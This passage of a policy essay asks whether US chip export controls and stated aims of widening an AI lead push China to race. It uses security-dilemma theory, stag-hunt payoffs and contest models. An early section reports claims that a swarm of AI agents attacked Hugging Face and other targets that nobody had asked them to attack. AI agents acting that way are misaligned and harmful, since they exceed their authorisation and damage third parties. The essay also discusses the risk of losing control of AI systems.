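# Security dilemmas in AI competition: whether announced efforts to keep a lead speed up rivals

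## Keeping a lead over China in AI, and the objection that it backfires

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Political scientists developed the idea with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. Officials and researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence. The United States is ahead in AI, China wants to catch up, and the American government has tried since 2022 to keep its lead.

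The policy works mainly through compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Advanced chips supply most of it. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best chips, and a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build the machines needed to make them. Tarun Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who works for the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute and "meaningfully lags only on compute". This is why the policy focuses so much on chips. A lead-preserving control is a measure one state uses to try to keep a rival behind, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips, chipmaking machines or access to AI models.

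Supporters of these controls think a lead keeps a dangerous technology away from authoritarian governments, and some want to use that lead to slow down safely and negotiate from strength. Critics answer that a state which announces such a plan gives its rival a reason to speed up, and that the rival would then have no reason to trust a later offer to negotiate.

### Amodei's plan to slow down inside a lead

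In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because, he writes, AI systems had begun to do part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

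Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company building the most capable models would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Pacing, as he uses the term, does not mean that anyone stops training models.

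Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Stefan Bauschard discusses the passage in *The Race to What?* (2026), a critical reply. If democracies slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which Amodei writes "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects those projects to run the alignment risks (roughly, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend) that American companies are working to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He thus frames the contest as existential, meaning that the loser's survival or political system is at stake.

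Amodei wants the American lead to grow. He calls for the United States to keep restricting sales to China of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Access to models is also in dispute. A few days before his essay appeared, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the practice common. Many Chinese readers saw Amodei's most explicit statement of his aim in the state-run *Global Times*, whose article the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). In the quoted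 passage, he writes that his measures, if done well, would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the following three to five years, which he calls the window in which AI matters most geopolitically. In the same essay he says that pacing on a global scale will need China's cooperation.

Amodei wants both because the American lead is short. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. But across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month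 counts". If China keeps its pace, a country that is six months ahead cannot slow down by two years and stay in front unless it first lengthens its lead or persuades China to slow down too.

Amodei's sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), restates the international step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the White House had since agreed with Beijing. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds a programme for American legislation, and its most concrete part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version and had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage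 of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report largely hostile to Amodei, he called those six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Amodei's second essay answers the objection that China will not wait by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much delay the precautions would cause. Eli Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of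 nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians from wide distributions, in a model of events nobody has yet observed. If they are roughly right, the proposed law would cause delays shorter than a six-month lead and would not need China's consent.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as it can, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and try very hard for an international deal. He would turn to slowing China down only if that failed and China seemed set on racing whatever happened. Both men want restraint and an agreement that eventually includes China, but they disagree about whether the United States should try to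 hold China back before it tries to negotiate.

### Where the strategy came from, and what the lead is for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the policy in a September 2022 speech. He said the United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later.

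Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to AI systems far more capable than people in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected such systems to give their owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States and its allies use part of it for safety at the most dangerous moment, whereas a lead of a couple of months would force them to race through that period. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for a regime to stop the technology from spreading. He worried that without such an offer China might try to sabotage the Western effort.

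Four months later Amodei described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at low cost early in 2025, Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

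An interviewer from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked him that February how he reconciled this with his warnings about racing. He answered that the two were not really opposed, because his worry was a contest between equals. Anthropic makes the same argument in a policy paper on the year 2028, which calls for tighter compute controls and action against distillation so that democracies gain a "commanding lead" and avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. On this view, a wide gap is safer because the leader can be careful without falling behind.

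By June 2026 the argument put more weight on military power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He argues that members of a democratic coalition should share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but thinks that if it doesn't, the coalition will leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. The Decoder responded to that passage with an article titled *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

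Advocates of a lead want it for different purposes, sometimes within a single text. Some want dominance for its own sake. President Trump, who opposes slowing down, says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). A second purpose is to have time for safety work, which uses up the lead because the follower can gain a month for each month of caution. A third is bargaining power, which requires the leader to keep the lead until negotiations and then give up some of it. All three begin with denying China chips, so at first they look much alike to Beijing.

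### The controls since 2022

The United States imposed controls on chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute. Controls on AI chips came later, and the United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls.

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
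- October 2023: it tightens the limits and catches chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the earlier ones.
- December 2024: it adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more types of equipment.
- January 2025: the Biden administration issues a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, with caps on compute exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdraws it in May.
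- April 2025: the Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia makes for China, and so halts its sale. In July it changes course, and in August it agrees to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the government. The Commerce Department writes case-by-case review of such sales into its rules in January 2026.
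- November 2026: members of both parties press for stricter controls in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

Three proposals matter most to Amodei. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asks Congress to pass them through the defence bill. The MATCH Act is meant to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

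*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November push followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Congressional negotiators confirmed on 12 November that they were adding three chip-control bills to the defence bill, and talks were still going on at the start of December. Both details come from a partisan newsletter, alimcforever's *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of "National Security"* (2026), so they deserve some caution. The newsletter also reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with Chinese firms that rent chips in foreign data centres, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and that the bill then sat in a Senate committee for most of the year.

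### The objection as a chain of claims

Critics usually state their case in one breath: the controls will only make China race harder. Taken apart, it consists of four claims.

1. China notices the measure and the purpose behind it.
2. It reads the measure as a threat.
3. It responds by speeding up its own effort.
4. When the United States later offers to negotiate, it disbelieves the offer.

Nobody seriously disputes that China notices US efforts to keep a lead in AI. The Commerce Department publishes its rules, and China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared, KPBS reported. But a chip ban and a declared intention to widen the gap are separate pieces of information, and although Washington cannot hide the ban, it can choose what to say about it. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*,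 freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci allows that the arguments for export controls may be sound but objects to putting them at the front of a proposed partnership. If he is right, some of the damage can be avoided without changing the controls. Critics who think denying China chips is itself the provocation have to oppose the controls too.

Whether China sees the controls as a threat depends partly on what it would have believed without them. Supporters can argue that any Chinese government would feel threatened by a large American lead in AI, however it came about, so the controls add little to the threat. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that an overwhelming lead would itself look to Beijing like "a closing window". Anthropic's argument that a wide gap is stabilising depends on how the leader behaves once it feels secure,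 while Bauschard is concerned that the follower may see the gap opening and act before the lead is established.

A rival can respond to a lead without speeding up its own AI work. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. These are forms of preventive action, which a state takes now because waiting would mean facing a stronger rival. Preventive action can be sabotage, an attack or a crash programme, but only a crash programme speeds up the state's own work. A state that falls far behind might also try less hard, which economists who study contests call the discouragement effect. And a state that tries harder may still get less done if export controls take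 away the chips it needs. Supporters of the controls rely heavily on that last possibility, arguing that wanting to go faster does not give Beijing the compute to do it.

The claim about the later offer concerns assurance, a promise that the other side's restraint or compliance will not be exploited. Falcucci finds it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after an American executive has called it a "grave danger", although he notes that Amodei points to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Washington and Moscow held in the middle of the Cold War. The terms of the offer also matter. If the United States keeps its export controls while it pursues coordination, as Amodei proposes in the sequel, it is not offering relief from them, so China would have to want something else from the talks. Aschenbrenner answered that a rival that knows it cannot win has no better option than to accept,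 but the rival would still have to believe that the winner would keep its word.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false, and how much each one matters depends on what the lead is for. China could speed up and still fall further behind, if the controls slow it more than the extra effort helps. In that case the objection fails for anyone who wanted dominance. China could also continue at the same pace but refuse every later proposal, which would wreck a plan for a treaty but do little harm to a plan to gain a few months for safety work.

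### What "speeding up" can mean

Acceleration means that the rival moves faster than it would have without the control. This can mean that the Chinese state and Chinese companies spend more on AI and chips, that China's own industry makes more or better chips, or that Chinese laboratories reach a given level of capability sooner.

Chinese chip spending, chip production and AI progress can move in different directions. China may spend more on replicating machines that its firms would otherwise have bought abroad, without improving its chips or models. An export control might also slow Chinese models for several years but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward. That trade is acceptable on Amodei's timeline, because he expects the important contest to take place within three to five years. Someone who expects a longer contest could accept all of his other estimates and still oppose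 the policy.

For each meaning, the question is whether the rise after October 2022 was larger than it would have been without the chip rules, and the rise alone does not show that. Some of the Chinese increase would have come without any controls. China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a 2017 plan, five years before the rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the rules, and companies in many countries then raised their spending on AI, though most of them were not subject to American controls.

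The effect on chip production is hard to measure from 2022, because the equipment controls go back to 2019 and China's industry was already responding to American pressure. The measures also have opposing effects. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers who can no longer buy the better product, while a ban on equipment makes it harder to supply those customers. An estimate that combines the two could come out near zero even if both had large effects. The loosening of controls on the H20 and H200 helps separate the two effects, because it returned some of those customers to Nvidia and left the equipment controls unchanged.

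Model progress is the hardest to judge. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of American controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Lifting the controls would remove only one of the two constraints, so the controls don't explain the whole shortage.

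The gap between the countries also depends on how fast American companies advance. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely, through means such as distillation, published techniques and stolen secrets. Suppose that following saves China six months, and that American companies hold each new model back for six months longer. Chinese laboratories would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A narrow gap can therefore mean that China is following well rather than speeding up, and Chinese progress might slow for reasons unrelated to chips.

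## How defensive measures come to look like threats

The claim that China will read American controls as a threat draws on the idea of the "security dilemma", a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. Herz started from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Without that protection, he argued, even groups that aren't greedy have to worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they gather power to be safe, and their neighbours respond by doing the same.

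Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, reached a similar view at about the same time and focused on what governments can know about each other. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful can't give a rival the same certainty. It also struggles to imagine that anyone could fear it, so it takes the rival's arming as a sign of hostility. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's work, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming this suspicion.

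*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the starting point for most later writing on the subject, including writing about AI. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone, but states have few protective measures of that kind. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Even if British ministers honestly said they had no wish to do this, other countries still had to plan for it.

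Robert Jervis compared two models of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, each side arms out of fear and takes the other's response as proof of bad intentions, which leaves both worse off although neither wanted to attack. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor who thinks the defenders are weak or unwilling to fight, so the defenders should show strength early. The two models give opposite advice about the same rival. Charles Glaser points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, because states that want only security can end up competing without any errors in reasoning.

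Mistakes about another state's motives make the security dilemma worse. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Acheson added that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." He was so sure the treaty was harmless that he treated any objection to it as an admission of aggressive intent. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

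American officials described the chip rules of October 2022 much as Acheson had described the treaty. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, collects their statements. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo denied that the United States was seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied that it was trying to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. Outside the government, the analyst Gregory Allen wrote that the rules were meant to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". A semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier they would have considered such rules an act of war. The officials may have been sincere, but the rules restricted the supply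 of advanced chips to civilian companies as well as to the military.

### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, to explain the problem. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead.

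Suppose two states can each hold back on AI or race. The numbers below are illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back.

- Holding back is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. Both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the other will hold back will race.

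Suppose that a government sees being left behind as existential and scores it −6 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6, and the condition becomes 10*p* − 6 ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 8/9. A government that is 75 per cent confident in its rival would hold back in the first case and race in the second, even though its trust in the rival hasn't changed. Existential framing therefore matters even when it contains no threat. Amodei's warning about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead raises the level of trust Americans would want before slowing down. His hope that a coalition will "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes can do the same in Beijing.

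The example also helps explain the disagreement over whether a wide gap is safer. A state with a long lead has time to notice that its rival is racing and to respond, so it loses less if it is exploited. If that outcome is worth 1 to the leader rather than 0, the leader's threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while the follower's may have risen to 8/9. Anthropic's argument that a commanding lead allows caution and Bauschard's worry about a closing window can both be right, because the first is about the leader's side of this calculation and the second is about the follower's. Jervis saw a problem with seeking safety by being stronger than everyone else, which is that it also gives a state a secure base from which to exploit them. He thought it better for a state to lose little if others cheat but a great deal if cooperation breaks down.

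A danger that both sides share can make restraint more attractive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three risks of racing: that the rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. If both governments thought the third risk so great that a mutual race was as bad as being left behind, at −6, then holding back would be worth 10*p* − 6 and racing 9*p* − 6. Restraint would be better at any positive level of trust. This requires leaders to dread losing control of AI as much as losing to the rival, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

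Real governments make repeated choices. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before it risks more. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is small enough to serve as one such step, provided China can see that the United States is keeping to it.

### Where AI belongs among Jervis's four cases

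According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends heavily on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. Combining these two conditions gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defensive from offensive measures** | Doubly dangerous: a state can protect itself only by threatening others. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma remains, but states can find policies that leave all of them fairly safe. Most of history is like this. |
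| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States that plan to attack give warning by the weapons they acquire. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

Defensive uses of AI are clearly hard to distinguish from offensive ones. The same data centre can train a customer-service chatbot, test a model for safety or help to plan a military operation. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

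Kot argues that this uncertainty depends on which country owns the technology as well as on the technology itself. In China's case, he looks at how far private firms have to serve the state's aims and how closely civilian and military industry depend on each other. When both are true to a high degree, a foreign government can't be confident that a chip sold to a civilian company will stay in civilian use. From the 1990s, American policy was to approve sales of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Xi Jinping's government tied companies and the armed forces more closely together, Washington found it harder to distinguish between the two kinds of sale, and it eventually restricted the whole country's access to advanced technology.

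In Kot's account, therefore, Chinese policies already looked threatening to Washington before October 2022. Beijing could regard them as ordinary self-strengthening, while Washington saw every Chinese technology company as a possible supplier to the army. Kot relies on a single case, and he warns that it may exaggerate the contrast between a free American market and a state-run Chinese one. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society and a partner in a consultancy, thinks the contrast is exaggerated. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he writes that every military tries to use civilian technology, and that the leading American AI companies are the ones that have openly formed partnerships with their country's military and intelligence services. If he is right, Chinese analysts have as much trouble separating Anthropic or OpenAI from the Pentagon as American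 analysts have separating Alibaba from the People's Liberation Army.

It is harder to judge whether AI favours attack or defence. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues review expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. Others fear that AI could find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Still others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

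Jervis offers two tests for this question. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on the means of attack. Followers in AI have so far needed to spend less, because they can learn from published methods and from the outputs of stronger models. The second test is whether moving first gives a state an advantage. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a small early lead could grow quickly, and the advantage of moving first would be large.

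No state can defend its cities against nuclear weapons, but Jervis counts them as favouring defence because an attacker would be destroyed in return. As long as American and Chinese nuclear forces can survive a first strike, a six-month lead in AI doesn't allow either country to conquer the other. AI therefore seems to belong in the upper right of the table today, where the dilemma operates but governments have room to manage it. It would move to the upper left if a lead in AI allowed a country to disarm a nuclear power, or became permanent before the follower could respond.

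It would also move there if leaders only believed these things. Jervis judged that trenches and machine guns had already given defenders the advantage in Europe by the early 20th century, so the powers could have been in the safest of his four cases. But their leaders believed that a quick attack would win, and they planned accordingly. An AI company or a president who publicly predicts that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world encourages the same kind of planning, even if the prediction is wrong.

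### Why a lead for safety looks like a lead for dominance

An AI lead sought for safety research differs from one sought for dominance only in how the government later uses it, and China has to decide how to respond before that happens.

Observers can learn something from how much a state asks for. Jervis cites the London naval conference of 1930, where Japan wanted heavy cruisers equal to 70 per cent of the American number and the United States insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference made an American attack possible, and that people in Japan would conclude that Washington wanted to keep that option. Sullivan gave the old American aim in chips as a lead of a couple of generations, which China could compare with a plausible need for insurance, but the newer aim of "as large of a lead as possible" gives China no definite size to compare.

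The American government's stated aims also make an American lead look more threatening. Aschenbrenner's plan assumed that Washington would use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. An AI company may sincerely want the lead for safety work, but China has to deal with the government that controls the army and the export licences. Triolo takes the American talk of a decisive advantage to mean bringing the losing country "to its knees" and perhaps changing its regime. Amodei's published words are milder, but a cautious official in Beijing would still have to consider the harsher reading, since the same lead would make either policy possible.

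A state can make its intentions clearer by giving up something that only an aggressor would need. Jervis suggested that a nuclear power could forgo research into hunting the other side's missile submarines. The AI equivalent might be a commitment not to build systems for tracking a rival's nuclear forces. This would address the most important fear, and the United States could do it without selling China any chips. But a general-purpose model can be turned to such work at short notice, so China would have to rely on the promise much more than if the United States had agreed not to build a fleet.

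### What announcing a control adds to imposing it

A speech about the purpose of a chip ban takes no further chips away from China, but it can affect what China does next.

Declaring the purpose of a ban gives Beijing evidence of intent. Without a stated purpose, China could interpret a ban as a response to a particular military programme, as a bargaining chip, or as the start of a campaign to keep it behind in everything. Sullivan's speech supported the last interpretation, and Yellen's assurance in April 2023 contradicted it. Silence might not have achieved much, since Beijing could have guessed the purpose from the breadth of the rules alone. But officials have less room to disagree about a declared purpose than about a guess.

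Announcements also affect the disagreement, found in any country that buys foreign technology, between people who want to keep buying the best product and people who want to build a domestic one whatever it costs. A temporary ban gives the second group a weak argument, because a factory takes years to pay for itself and the foreign product may be back on sale by then. A declared policy of staying as far ahead as possible gives them a stronger argument, because it implies that the United States will eventually restrict other important products, including ones that Chinese companies can still buy. Chinese chipmakers, who stand to gain the customers, can quote the American speeches to support their case. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar process in the United States, where much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry.

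Finally, advance notice lets buyers stockpile. American negotiators spent November 2026 openly discussing which chip controls to put into the defence bill, and a Chinese company that followed the news had good reason to order early. Stockpiling brings spending forward and weakens a control for its first months or years, until the stock runs out. It doesn't improve China's chip industry. Of the three effects, this is the one that depends on the announcement's timing rather than its tone.

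Statements about keeping a lead may also affect how much rivals think a lead is worth. During the Cold War, Jervis argued that other countries' ideas about whether nuclear superiority mattered came largely from the American debate. He thought few of them would have worried so much about missile counts if American leaders had consistently said that a secure deterrent was enough and that more missiles were a waste of money. Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. They don't test this prediction. The argument is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because Chinese engineers use frontier models and can judge for themselves what a lead is worth.

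Governments still have good reasons to announce controls. Companies need to know the rules to follow them, and penalties deter only smugglers who have heard of them. Public rules can also deter the rival government, but only if it can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour. For example, the United States could say that it will tighten the limits if Chinese chips turn up in a particular weapon. A ban that applies whatever China does has no such effect. Jervis warns that if coercion doesn't make cooperation the rival's better choice, it mainly persuades the rival that it faces an aggressor.

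Allies also need to know why the United States restricts exports. If only the United States stopped selling chipmaking machines, Dutch and Japanese firms could take the orders, and their governments need reasons they can defend in public before they give up that business. Washington has also used rules that reach beyond its borders, and Triolo complains that these have dragged Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea into the contest.

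An announcement can also reassure a rival that restrictions will be limited. The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the United States would restrict only a few technologies critical to its security and guard those closely. A rival that believed this promise would know which purchases were safe and would have less reason to replace everything. Triolo thinks the administration undermined this message. The same officials who promised a small yard listed chips, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security. The October 2022 rules treated logic chips made by 14- and 16-nanometre processes as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. Washington has since tightened its limits for AI chips more than once and added more than a thousand Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names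 organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

Supporters of the controls can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the limits, so fixed limits would soon have restricted very little. But officials can't reassure China with a fixed boundary while also moving it to keep up with the technology. Amodei and others who want tighter controls have to accept that each round of tightening makes the next promise to limit the controls less believable.

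These reasons justify publishing the rule, its military purpose and its limits, but none of them requires an American official to say that the United States wants the largest possible lead. Such statements may help pass a law by winning votes in Congress, but they do more harm than good abroad.

### If China would race anyway

All of this assumes that China might be a security-seeking state, which wants to keep what it has, rather than an expansionist one, which wants more even when it is safe. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in the 1990s that the dilemma explains little once an expansionist state is present. States that wanted only security, and knew the others did too, would have no need to arm, and those that arm against a real expansionist have understood the situation correctly. On this view, a China determined to dominate AI will go as fast as it can whatever Washington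 says, and American restraint would only help it.

Changing one number in the illustrative game shows Schweller's point. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to China, more than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint at every level of trust. No assurance would change China's choice, so the United States would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making a race harder to win.

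Glaser replies that governments don't know each other's motives. If Washington knew that China was expansionist, it could ignore the dilemma, but since it doesn't know, it has to choose a policy that will do reasonably well either way. A state can also be both expansionist and frightened. Even an expansionist government has a limited budget and other uses for the money, so a new threat can still persuade it to spend more on AI.

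Even slight doubt about China's motives can be enough to make the United States race. Suppose a security-seeking China would certainly hold back and an expansionist one would certainly race. With the original payoffs, the United States should hold back if it is at least two-thirds confident that China is security-seeking. If it scores being left behind at −6, it needs to be eight-ninths confident, so a suspicion slightly above one in nine is enough to make it race. The two countries could then end up racing even if both wanted only security. Schweller is right that reassurance would be wasted on a committed expansionist, but Washington can't use his argument to determine whether China is one.

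A chip ban can contribute to a security dilemma even though it gives the United States no new weapon and no country is obliged to supply its rivals. The dilemma depends on how a measure affects the other side's security, and Jervis included far more than weapons. He noted that countries that depend on imports try to secure their supplies against a war, sometimes by seizing territory, and that this partly explains Japan's expansion before the Second World War. A state that can't buy advanced chips may reasonably expect to be weaker in a future crisis.

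China has responded to American chip controls by restricting its own exports. In April 2025 its Commerce Ministry began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Triolo says that all American missile guidance systems use such magnets, and he attributes the licensing to the chip controls. They can't be the whole explanation, because the licensing came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Still, the licensing fits the pattern of a response in kind, and it didn't involve speeding up China's AI work.

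Denial still differs from an ordinary arms build-up because a country that loses access to advanced chips has to respond without them, whereas a country that sees its neighbour launch a warship can order one of its own. The security dilemma explains why the country without chips would want to try harder, but not whether it could develop AI faster.

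## Models of when a hindered rival speeds up

A chip ban can give China a stronger reason to compete in AI while making it more expensive to do so. Whether China speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Economists can compare the two with a Tullock contest, a simple model that Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying for government favours. Each contestant chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

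### Higher stakes against higher costs

Suppose side *i* makes effort *eᵢ* and its opponent makes effort *eⱼ*. Side *i* values winning over losing at *Vᵢ*, and each unit of effort costs it *cᵢ*, so its expected gain is *Vᵢeᵢ*/(*eᵢ* + *eⱼ*) − *cᵢeᵢ*. Let *v* = *V*/*c*, a side's stakes divided by its cost per unit of effort. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own effort.

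1. Each side adds effort until one more unit gains it only as much as the unit costs. For side *i* this happens when *vᵢeⱼ* = (*eᵢ* + *eⱼ*)².
2. For the opponent it happens when *vⱼeᵢ* = (*eᵢ* + *eⱼ*)². The two left-hand sides must be equal, so *eⱼ* = *eᵢvⱼ*/*vᵢ*.
3. Putting this back into the condition for side *i* gives *eᵢ* = *vᵢ*²*vⱼ*/(*vᵢ* + *vⱼ*)².

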